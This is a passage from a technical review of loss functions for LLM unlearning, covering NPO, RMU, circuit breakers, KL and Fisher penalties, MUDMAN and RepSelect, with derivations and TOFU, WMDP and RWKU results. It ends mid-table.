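Gradient ascent may not remove the behaviour even when it damages the model. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* reports that models edited this way still recognise the target data and treat it as a signal.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of answers. DPO takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ and minimises

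$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where π₀ is the frozen copy, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant that the editor chooses. A forget set contains only rejected answers, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the preferred one. If *r* = π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is the ratio of the edited model's probability for the whole answer to the frozen copy's, what remains is

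$$L_{NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(-\beta\ln r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Since $r^\beta$ is positive, this loss can never fall below zero. For the gradient, note that the frozen copy does not change, so $\nabla r^{\beta} = \beta r^{\beta}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm then gives

$$\nabla L_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

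This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The table gives the weight for β = 0.1. In gradient ascent, the weight would be 1 in every row. The step counts assume an idealised case in which a step of weight 1 always lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.

| Fall in log-probability | Weight under NPO | Steps under NPO | Steps under gradient ascent |
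|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 42 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.013 | about 760 | 50 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier. The weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. The drift continues under NPO because the loss reaches its minimum only when the answer has a probability of zero. The parameter β sets how soon the gradient shrinks. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, while with β = 1 the factor that scales the gradient drops to 0.013 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 5.

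NPO was a clear advance in 2024. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested methods for removing 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU from a model, only NPO combined with ordinary prediction loss on the remaining authors both passed their test of forgetting and kept most of the model's performance.

One weakness comes from the fact that *r* covers the whole answer. Suppose the log-probability has fallen by 20. In a ten-token answer, that cuts each token's probability to about 14% of its old value on average, but in a hundred-token answer only to about 82%. NPO gives both answers a weight of 0.24, so it eases off long answers while most of their words are still likely. SimNPO, a variant that Fan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the average log-probability per token instead and does without the frozen copy:

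$$L_{SimNPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is an optional margin. The push now depends on how likely the answer is at present, not on how far it has fallen, so answers that the model never thought likely get less of it.

### Pushing down only the unwanted words

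NPO can still do a lot of damage to a model. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, and the model's utility score dropped from 0.76 to 0.11. They attribute the drop to treating every word of a forget example as a target. In "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", only the place is private, but the loss also lowers the probability of "was born in", which the model needs when writing about other people.

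They therefore had GPT-4, or a small model called DistilBERT, mark the unwanted words, and applied NPO to those alone. Utility still fell by 74%. Adding cross-entropy on the other words of the same sentences slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Zhou and colleagues trace the rest to the softmax: a token's probability falls if its own logit drops, but it also falls if every other logit rises, and that second route disturbs predictions that have nothing to do with the target. Their final loss works on the unwanted word's logit directly:

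$$L_{logit} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_{0} - z_{\theta})\big)\big]$$

Here $z_0$ is the logit in the frozen copy and $z_\theta$ is the logit in the edited model, averaged over the unwanted tokens. Combined with cross-entropy on the remaining words, this loss made the model forget roughly as much as NPO did while keeping most of its utility.

This works well when the sensitive information is in a few words. But a usable explanation of an attack technique may contain no single hazardous word, in which case it is unclear what GPT-4 should mark.

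### Training towards a replacement answer

An editor can also specify what the model should do instead. Ordinary cross-entropy on a replacement answer *ỹ* is enough:

$$L_{rep} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

The loss pushes each replacement token up with a force of 1 − *p*, which vanishes once the model has learned the answer. The loss therefore cannot grow in size without limit, as it can in gradient ascent. The old answer loses probability only because the new one gains it. The downward push on the old answer's tokens is proportional to their probability, so it also fades, and the old answer can remain a likely second choice. Guo and colleagues' injection loss, which trained the model to assign athletes to the wrong sport, is of this type.

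The most common replacement answer is some version of "I don't know", but the model can lower the loss by giving that reply to everything. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models trained on such replies began to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions. Training on a made-up but plausible answer to each question avoids this problem, but someone has to write those answers, and the model then states falsehoods confidently.

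DPO can combine both ideas, with the replacement as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses it as its main removal term on the grounds that a preferred reply discourages the model from making things up after the edit. If *s* is the quantity inside the σ of the DPO loss, the gradient is weighted by σ(−*s*), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the answers widens. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even while the replacement's log-probability drops, as long as the old answer's drops faster.

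*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent TOFU scores for gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and training on "I don't know". Each cell shows the model's remaining utility, then how well it forgot, and higher is better for both.

| Removal term | Preservation term | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Prediction loss | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |
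| Gradient ascent | KL divergence | 0.00 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.90 |
| NPO | Prediction loss | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| NPO | KL divergence | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.77 |
| DPO | Prediction loss | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| "I don't know" | Prediction loss | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| Their own method | KL divergence | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.89 |

Of the standard losses, only NPO left a usable model in every case. Gradient ascent with prediction loss did better than NPO at 10% but destroyed the model at 5%, so it is hard to rely on. The replacement losses did well when there was little to forget. At 1%, or 40 questions, DPO kept a utility of about 0.76, and the "I don't know" loss produced more forgetting than any other standard loss (0.77). At 5%, or 200 questions, both reduced utility to zero.

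The last row is Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' own method, which trains small gates to damp selected MLP neurons. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The table also covers only facts about invented people. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, argues that deleting a defined dataset is a different objective from removing knowledge or making a model refuse, so a good score on TOFU may be little evidence that a method stops a model from helping with a cyberattack.

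### Steering activations towards a random vector

Losses on words act on particular sentences, but hazardous knowledge can come out in wordings that the forget set never included. Li and colleagues therefore put their loss on the activations. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that any hazardous text produces the same meaningless vector at one chosen layer ℓ. The full loss is

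$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(t) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(t) - h_{\theta_0}^{(\ell)}(t)\big\|^2$$

where *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at token *t* after layer ℓ.

Before training, the editor draws a random steering vector *u*, scales it to length 1 and keeps it fixed. The target activation is *cu*, where the steering coefficient *c* sets the length. At each training step, the editor runs a batch of hazardous text through the edited model and measures how far each activation lies from this target. The editor also runs a batch of harmless text through both the edited model and the frozen copy. The second term, RMU's own preservation term with weight α, penalises any difference between the two models' activations.

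The gradient of the first term with respect to an activation *h* is 2(*h* − *cu*). Its size is proportional to the distance between *h* and the target *cu*, and it is zero at the target, so RMU has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

If the edit succeeds, the layers above ℓ receive nearly the same vector for every token of a hazardous text, so they have almost no information about what the question was. Dang, Pham and colleagues show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this should make the model less confident in every token it generates. On 3,260 WMDP questions, they found that the highest logit at each generated token was typically lower after the edit. The result is a wrong or nonsensical answer. The knowledge may still be in the model, and Li and colleagues themselves suspect that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more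 than unlearns it".

**Which layers to train.** Li and colleagues compute the loss at layer ℓ and update only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Layers above ℓ don't affect the activation at ℓ, so they get no gradient from either term. If a mask leaves only weights above ℓ trainable, RMU will therefore change nothing. Editors are otherwise free to choose which weights to train, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the updated layers, the types of weight and the steering coefficient independently.

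Activations usually get longer from layer to layer. Dang and colleagues found that the removal term fails to converge when the activations on hazardous text are longer than *c*, so a coefficient that works at layer 7 can fail in the middle of the network. They also found that later layers are less sensitive to disturbances, so a disturbance there has to be larger to have the same effect. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets *c* to a multiple of the activation's length and works at most layers.

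Good settings also vary by task. A teaching example from Bau Lab's *AI Safety* uses *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200. *REVS* (2024) tuned RMU to remove single sensitive tokens from Llama-3-8B, and settled on 1 for both *c* and α for social security numbers and 1,000 for both for email addresses.

In Li and colleagues' first version, the target was the frozen copy's activation shifted towards ignorance. For each topic, they computed the shift by subtracting the activation for a prompt such as "You are an expert at penetration testing" from the one for "You are a novice at penetration testing". The published method uses a random vector instead, which is simpler and needs no list of topics.

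According to Dang and colleagues, the random vector's entries are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so they are all positive and any two such vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The choice of direction also has side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the edited models scored higher on a test of truthful answers while still unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction gives the editor no control over meaning, and proposes a vector of +1s and −1s, each scaled by how important its dimension is to the forget text.

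In 2024, the first version of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions in WMDP from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the same model, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with replacement answers and a KL term, left the biology score at 59.5% and lowered MMLU to 45.2%. The scores and the model are old, but these results are why RMU became the usual baseline for removing hazardous knowledge.

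This part of the loss typically fails by removing too much. RMU also removed much of the introductory virology and computer security knowledge that MMLU tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to their retain set of Wikipedia articles, which gives the loss little information about where hazardous knowledge ends and ordinary knowledge of the subject begins. A harmless question can also trigger the misdirection if it contains words that are common in the forget set.

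### Representation rerouting, or circuit breakers

Andy Zou and colleagues proposed a related loss in 2024, known as circuit breakers. It gives the activations no target and only requires them to stop pointing where they used to:

$$L_{RR} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\theta_0}(x),\,h_\theta(x))\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the edited model's activation points the same way as the frozen copy's and 0 when the two are at right angles. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the loss stops pushing the activations apart once they reach a right angle. This method doesn't require sampling a steering vector or tuning its length. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on harmless text close to the frozen copy's.

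The gradient's size is sin φ/‖*h*‖, where φ is the angle between the two activations. At the first step, the edited model and the frozen copy are identical, so φ and the gradient are both zero. Training presumably starts because of small rounding errors, which Adam then scales up. After that, the gradient grows as φ increases, until ReLU sets it to zero at 90 degrees.

The forget set also differs from RMU's. It pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, so the rerouting acts while the model is producing a harmful answer, even if a jailbreak has already bypassed its usual refusal. This suits developers who care more about preventing harmful output than about removing knowledge of a subject. However, the loss doesn't specify what should come next, so the model may break off into nonsense. Bau Lab asks whether gibberish from RMU amounts to safety, and the same question applies here.

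### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

So far the evidence for each loss comes from one kind of target. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested whether a loss designed for dangerous knowledge also works on toxic language. They had reason to doubt it. Earlier studies suggest that further training leaves the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged. Training against toxicity, however, changes the activations just enough to avoid the toxic directions, which remain in the network.

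For dangerous knowledge they modified RMU, replacing the squared distances with cosines. The removal term becomes

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\sum_{t\in x}\left(1 - \frac{h_\theta(t)\cdot u}{\|h_\theta(t)\|\,\|u\|}\right)$$

Only the direction of the activation matters here, so *c* cancels out and no longer has to be matched to the depth of the layer. The preservation term also uses a cosine. The training procedure adjusts α as it runs.

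When they used this kind of loss on toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then wrote a different one. At each of several layers, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell toxic from harmless text by the frozen copy's activation at the last token. The probe's weights form a vector *w* that points in the direction of toxicity at that layer. The removal term penalises any component along it:

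$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{toxic}}\sum_{i\in I}\big(h_\theta^{(i)}(x)\cdot w^{(i)}\big)^2$$

where *I* is the set of chosen layers. The gradient with respect to the activation is 2(*h*·*w*)*w*, so the loss pushes only along the toxic direction and stops when the activation is at right angles to it. RMU replaces the whole vector and takes the meaning of the text with it. The probe loss leaves the other directions alone, and the model can still use them to write a sensible continuation.

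The direction that represents toxicity differs from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5. Atil and colleagues so trained a separate probe for each layer and applied the loss at nine layers spread over the network's depth. This cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

To compare methods, they multiplied the amount forgotten by the MMLU score, after correcting MMLU, and likewise WMDP accuracy, for guessing. Higher is better.

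| Model | Knowledge: unedited | RMU | Cosine loss | Toxicity: unedited | RMU | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The unedited models already score about 0.3 or more, because they get some WMDP questions wrong and don't respond to every prompt with abuse, so most of the gains from editing are modest. The highest possible score is also well below 1. A model with 65% on MMLU could not score above 0.53 even if the edit removed everything it targeted. With this formula, Llama's zero almost certainly means that the cosine loss ruined the model, reducing its MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing. RMU had no measurable effect on Llama or Qwen in these runs, despite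 its good results on Zephyr in 2024.

The toxicity columns are more consistent. RMU never beat the unedited model, and the probe loss beat it on all four. That supports the claim that the two targets need different losses, but it doesn't show which difference between the losses matters. The probe loss uses a meaningful direction instead of RMU's random one, and it acts on nine layers instead of one. When Atil and colleagues applied the probe loss to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to where it started. They report no run with random directions at nine layers, so part of the advantage may come from acting on more layers.

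They also compared their losses only with RMU and Adaptive RMU. Their toxic sentences come from ParaDetox, which pairs each toxic sentence with a polite rewrite. Training the model to produce the rewrites would have been an obvious baseline, and it might have worked as well as their losses.

### Matching the term to the target

For hazardous knowledge, where a useless reply is acceptable, a loss on activations is the best-supported choice, though it still needs checking on each new model, given what happened to Llama. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the characteristic failure for this kind of target is that the removed skills can be recovered. The choice of loss may not do much to prevent this. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, found that almost every loss made the forget set look forgotten, but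 a little fine-tuning usually brought the ability back.

NPO or SimNPO suits the removal of individual facts and personal details, preferably with the loss confined to the words that state them. Training the model to answer "I don't know" is a reasonable alternative for a few dozen facts, but the 2026 TOFU scores are evidence against using it for a few hundred. Circuit breakers suit developers who want to interrupt harmful answers and do not mind how the interruption reads. For toxic language, direct evidence supports applying the probe loss at several layers. Paired rewrites are also plausible, but no comparison is available.

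To remove sycophancy, the loss has to train the model to give a replacement answer, because the model still has to respond well to the same prompts. RMU would scramble the activations on any question in which the user voices an opinion. NPO would push down the sycophantic answer, but the softmax derivatives show that when a loss pushes one token down, the other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model is about to write "You're right" and the loss suppresses that phrase, most of the probability goes to the next most likely opening, which may well be "Good point". The corrective answers that O'Brien and colleagues train on differ from prompt to prompt, so the model can't satisfy the loss with one stock phrase. It could still learn to contradict every user unless the training data also include users who are right.

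## The part of the loss that protects everything else

A removal term also damages anything else that relies on the same weights as its target, and the preservation term penalizes that damage. An editor can't check everything a model does at every training step, so the preservation term measures something narrower, such as the model's predictions on a sample of text or how far its weights have moved. It doesn't penalize damage that leaves this measurement unchanged.

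### Cross-entropy on the retain set

The cheapest option is to keep training the model on the retain set in the ordinary way:

$$L_{CE} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the probability of the words that occur in the retain examples, so the edited model can redistribute the rest of its probability among all other words without changing the loss. The formula doesn't include the frozen copy, so the loss can fall while the model drifts away from its old behaviour. Since no model predicts real text perfectly, the gradient is not zero at the start, and the term trains the model further on the retain set from the first step. If the set is small, the model may start to memorise it, which would make a low retain loss poor evidence of how the model behaves on other text.

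### KL divergence to the frozen copy

A KL term also penalises changes in the probability of words other than the actual next word. Suppose a retain example reads "Take the tablets with water", and only three words in the vocabulary could come last.

| | Frozen copy | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "water" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "food" | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
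| Probability of "wine" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Retain cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| KL, frozen copy first | 0 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| KL, edited model first | 0 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

For edit A with the frozen copy first, the sum is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.60} + 0.39\ln\frac{0.39}{0.20} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20} \approx 0 + 0.26 - 0.03 = 0.23$$

Edit A makes the model recommend wine twenty times as often, but cross-entropy stays the same because the probability of "water" is unchanged. Edit B almost eliminates a good answer, yet cross-entropy improves. The KL divergence rises in both cases.

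The order of the two models changes which damage costs more. With the frozen copy first, the divergence is largest when the edited model stops predicting a word that the frozen copy often predicted, so edit B scores about five times as badly as edit A. With the edited model first, the divergence is largest when the model starts predicting a word that the frozen copy almost never did, and the two edits score about the same. The gradients with respect to a word's logit, with *p* for the edited model and *p*₀ for the frozen copy, are

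$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_0\|p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - p_{0,j}, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\|p_0)}{\partial z_j} = p_j\left(\ln\frac{p_j}{p_{0,j}} - D_{KL}(p\|p_0)\right)$$

For "food" in edit B, these come to −0.38 and −0.04, so the penalty pushes a lost word back up about nine times as hard when the frozen copy comes first. For "wine" in edit A, they are 0.19 and 0.51, so the other order suppresses a new mistake more strongly. Putting the frozen copy first is therefore better for an editor who mainly fears losing abilities. For small changes, both orders are close to ½ Σ (*p* − *p*₀)²/*p*₀, so the choice makes little difference until the edit has changed the predictions substantially.

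Both gradients are zero at the start, when the two models are identical. A KL term therefore has no effect on the first step and only acts once there is damage to reduce. It also requires running the frozen copy on every retain example, or storing its predictions. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used KL with the frozen copy first to monitor damage, because they found that it was less noisy than retain cross-entropy and rose almost steadily during unlearning.

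The two terms performed about equally as penalties in a recent comparison, and neither protected much. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget facts about famous people from a benchmark called RWKU. Each cell gives the model's score on the facts it should forget (lower is better), then on neighbouring facts it should keep (higher is better). The scores measure how much of the correct answer the model's reply contains. The unedited model scored 76.9 and 87.6.

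| Removal term | No preservation term | Retain cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 / 79.8 | 68.8 / 81.4 | 66.1 / 75.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 / 72.1 | 33.9 / 73.4 | 34.3 / 73.7 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 / 77.0 | 52.0 / 78.3 | 45.0 / 78.0 |

NPO alone lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by 15.5 points. Adding a cross-entropy term recovered 1.3 of those points and adding a KL term recovered 1.6, but both made the model forget slightly less. A larger λ might have protected more of the neighbouring facts while weakening forgetting further.

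### Penalties on moving the weights

An editor can also penalise the change in the weights themselves:

$$L_{dist} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

If every *F_i* is 1, this is a plain distance penalty. It needs no retain data, and unlike weight decay it pulls each weight towards its old value instead of towards zero. But it treats all weights alike, although a small change to one weight can do more damage than a large change to another. A mask is an extreme version of the weighted penalty, infinite for some weights and zero for the rest.

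Elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method from continual learning, sets *F_i* to the Fisher information. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability, which for an edit would be computed on retain examples with the original weights. The choice has a close connection to KL. For a small change Δ in the weights,

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

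where *F* is the full Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights. That matrix is far too large to store for a language model, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight. This loses the interactions between weights. Suppose a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, and every entry of *F* is 1. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes nothing, while raising both costs 0.02 under the full formula. The diagonal version charges 0.01 in either case.

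A Fisher penalty adds little computation during the edit, since the editor computes *F* once and then needs neither the frozen copy's predictions nor the retain set. But *F* describes the model only near its starting point, and it is zero for any weight the model doesn't use on the retain examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their penalty on networks learning new tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about removing old behaviour from a language model.

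### Masking the updates that raise the retain loss

All of these penalties let the removal term do damage and then oppose it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to stop the damaging changes before they happen. For each weight, they compare the gradient of the removal loss, $g_u$, with the gradient of ordinary loss on retain text, $g_r$, and update the weight only if the signs match:

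$$g_{final} = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_u) = \mathrm{sign}(g_r) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To a first approximation, a step changes the retain loss by −η times the sum of $g_r\,g_{final}$ over all weights. Suppose three weights have removal gradients of 2, −1 and 3 and retain gradients of 1, 4 and −2. Without the mask, the step raises the retain loss by 8η. With the mask, only the first weight moves, and the retain loss falls by 2η. This protection is guaranteed only for small steps and only on the retain text that supplied the gradient. One batch gives unreliable signs, so Sondej and colleagues use a running average of retain gradients. They also have to compute these gradients from cross-entropy, at least at the start, because a KL gradient is zero then and has no sign.

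This mask changes at every step, whereas localisation fixes its mask before training. It is part of a larger procedure called MUDMAN. At each step, MUDMAN trains the main model a little on retain text and trains a second copy, the adversary, to do well on the forget set. It then computes the removal gradient on the adversary, scales it to a fixed overall size, masks it and applies it to the main model. From time to time it replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model. Sondej and colleagues suspect the adversary helps because suppressed parts of a model receive almost no gradient, and retraining reactivates them so the removal term can affect them. They changed only the first matrices of each MLP because editing other parts, such as the second MLP matrix, did more damage for less forgetting.

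MUDMAN was tested on Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, the models had to forget how to write Python while keeping their performance on Wikipedia text. In the other, they had to forget molecular biology texts while keeping their performance on the rest of the Pile, and WMDP's biology questions measured how much they had forgotten. An automated search tried hundreds of settings per method. It rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, in the WMDP test, lowered MMLU (without its biology and health questions) by more than one point. Models were scored after a fixed amount of retraining on the forgotten material. The baseline was TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker.

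Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. Most of that gain came from the sign mask. The adversary and the scaling helped in some set-ups and made no clear difference in others. The researchers removed TAR's first stage to fit it into their own training loop, so they did not test the full method. Their largest model had only one billion weights.

### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found a weakness in masking single weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradient for forgetting "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped by 84% with the gradient for another capital, but by only 7–10% with those for facts like "water contains hydrogen". They used the fact about Italy's capital to decide which parts of the update to block, then measured the damage to the fact about Spain's capital. Masking single weights reduced that damage but let some of it through, because the weights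 that matter for Italy are not exactly the ones that matter for Spain. The damage fell in the same rows and columns of the matrix, however, so blocking whole rows and columns reduced the damage to the Spanish fact from 33% to 5% of the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact.

The stripes come from how a weight gradient is built:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ is the input to the matrix at token *t*, and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. If many tokens share a component of their inputs, the same columns of the weight gradient are large for all of them. RepSelect finds and damps these shared components before it changes any weight.

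The procedure starts by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of removable extra weights, on the forget set for one epoch. This brings out behaviour that the model may normally suppress. With the adapter active, one pass over the forget set accumulates a single gradient of the removal loss (negated cross-entropy) for each MLP matrix, without changing the original weights. The procedure then discards the adapter and splits each gradient into rank-one parts, ordered by size, with a singular value decomposition. The size of a part is its singular value λ. For the 512 largest, RepSelect shrinks the input directions according to

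$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of part *i* and $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest of the 512 values. It treats the output directions in the same way. A part that was ten times as large as the smallest therefore shrinks by ten twice, and ends up at a tenth of the smallest part's size. The method then makes one change to the weights, *W* ← *W* − α*G*, where *G* is the filtered gradient and α the strength. The version in the main experiments uses no retain set to compute the update. Its protection rests on the assumption that the most prominent directions in the forget gradient are the ones other text depends on too.

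Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7 billion weights, 2.4 billion active per token). The five targets were the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, facts about ten famous people from RWKU, answers that encourage animal abuse, and sycophancy. The forget sets had between 250 and 894 examples. The baselines were NPO, SimNPO, RMU, GradDiff (gradient ascent plus retain loss) and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards an altered version of its own predictions. Every method stopped once the KL divergence from the frozen copy on 128 Wikipedia passages passed 0.01. An attacker then retrained the model for ten epochs on similar harmful material, and the score was the highest probability per token that the model gave to held-out harmful answers.

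In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect lowered that probability at least four times as much as the best baseline, and up to 40 times as much. On the WMDP biology questions, Llama gave the correct answer a probability of 16.8% with no edit, 14.8% after NPO and 3.8% after RepSelect, which lowered its MMLU score only from 64.0% to 63.8%. The ratios are large largely because the baselines barely moved under such a strict limit on damage. But when Sondej and colleagues raised the limit to 0.3 for the biology questions, RepSelect reached 0.5% while every baseline stayed above 11%, so the strict limit doesn't explain the whole gap. At the higher limit, RepSelect also lowered the MMLU score from about 71% to 49% (they scored MMLU differently in this test).

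The effect on dispositions was smaller. RepSelect's reduction for animal abuse was about 13% after the attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% cut per token leaves a 50-token answer with only 0.1% of its original probability. That figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same cruelty in many others. The adapter mattered more here than for WMDP, and leaving it out reduced the gain on RWKU, sycophancy and animal abuse by between 14% and 66%.

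The explanation given for RepSelect's success is only partly convincing. It describes the small directions that RepSelect edits as specific to the forget set. In Llama's tenth layer, though, the ten largest directions accounted for 19.3% of the variation in activations on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, while directions 300 to 400 accounted for 5.0% and 3.6%. The large directions are therefore more specific to the forget set than the small ones. A simpler explanation, supported by another measurement, is that editing a small direction does less damage because retain text uses each large direction about four times as heavily as each small one. In the experiments, a retraining attacker also put about a third of its weight change into the 50 largest directions, while RepSelect put only about 6% of its own there, which may be why the attack undoes so little of the edit.

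A variant that they now recommend fits this simpler account better. If *g* is the gradient of the removal loss and *F* measures how strongly retain text constrains each direction, the best small change under a Fisher penalty solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}g$$

The solution divides the removal gradient in each direction by that direction's importance to the retain text. The newer variant approximates this by taking its directions from the retain gradient and dividing by squared singular values, so filtering the update can be nearly the same calculation as adding a penalty. On RWKU with Qwen3.5-9B, this variant lowered the probability after the attack to 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the directions came from the forget set.

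### Subjects with harmful and harmless uses

Analysing malware and writing it draw on much of the same knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, protects the harmless half of such a subject with a hard constraint. The editor runs harmless questions from the subject through the model and collects the activations *h* that enter a chosen weight matrix. The next step is to average $hh^{\top}$ over all tokens and find the smallest set of directions *V* that holds 95% of the activations' squared length. Every weight change then goes through a projection that removes those directions:

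$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

If an activation lies entirely within *V*, the projection turns it into zero, so the matrix's output doesn't change whatever Δ*W* is. The remaining 5% isn't protected in this way. The method is a form of null-space projection, which formula-based edits also use, and Ronchetti gives a trained version and a formula version. The trained version raises cross-entropy on hazardous text but caps the loss, so it can't grow without limit as it does under plain gradient ascent.

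The harmless questions came from ConceptGuard, a set of 2,595 pairs that match a hazardous question with a harmless one from the same domain. Ronchetti used 2,076 of the harmless questions to find the protected directions and kept 519 pairs for testing. The edit used 800 passages of cybersecurity text and changed only the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The protected directions took up 8% of the available dimensions there on average, which left plenty of room for an edit. The table gives percentages before and after the trained version.

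| Model | Hazardous questions answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
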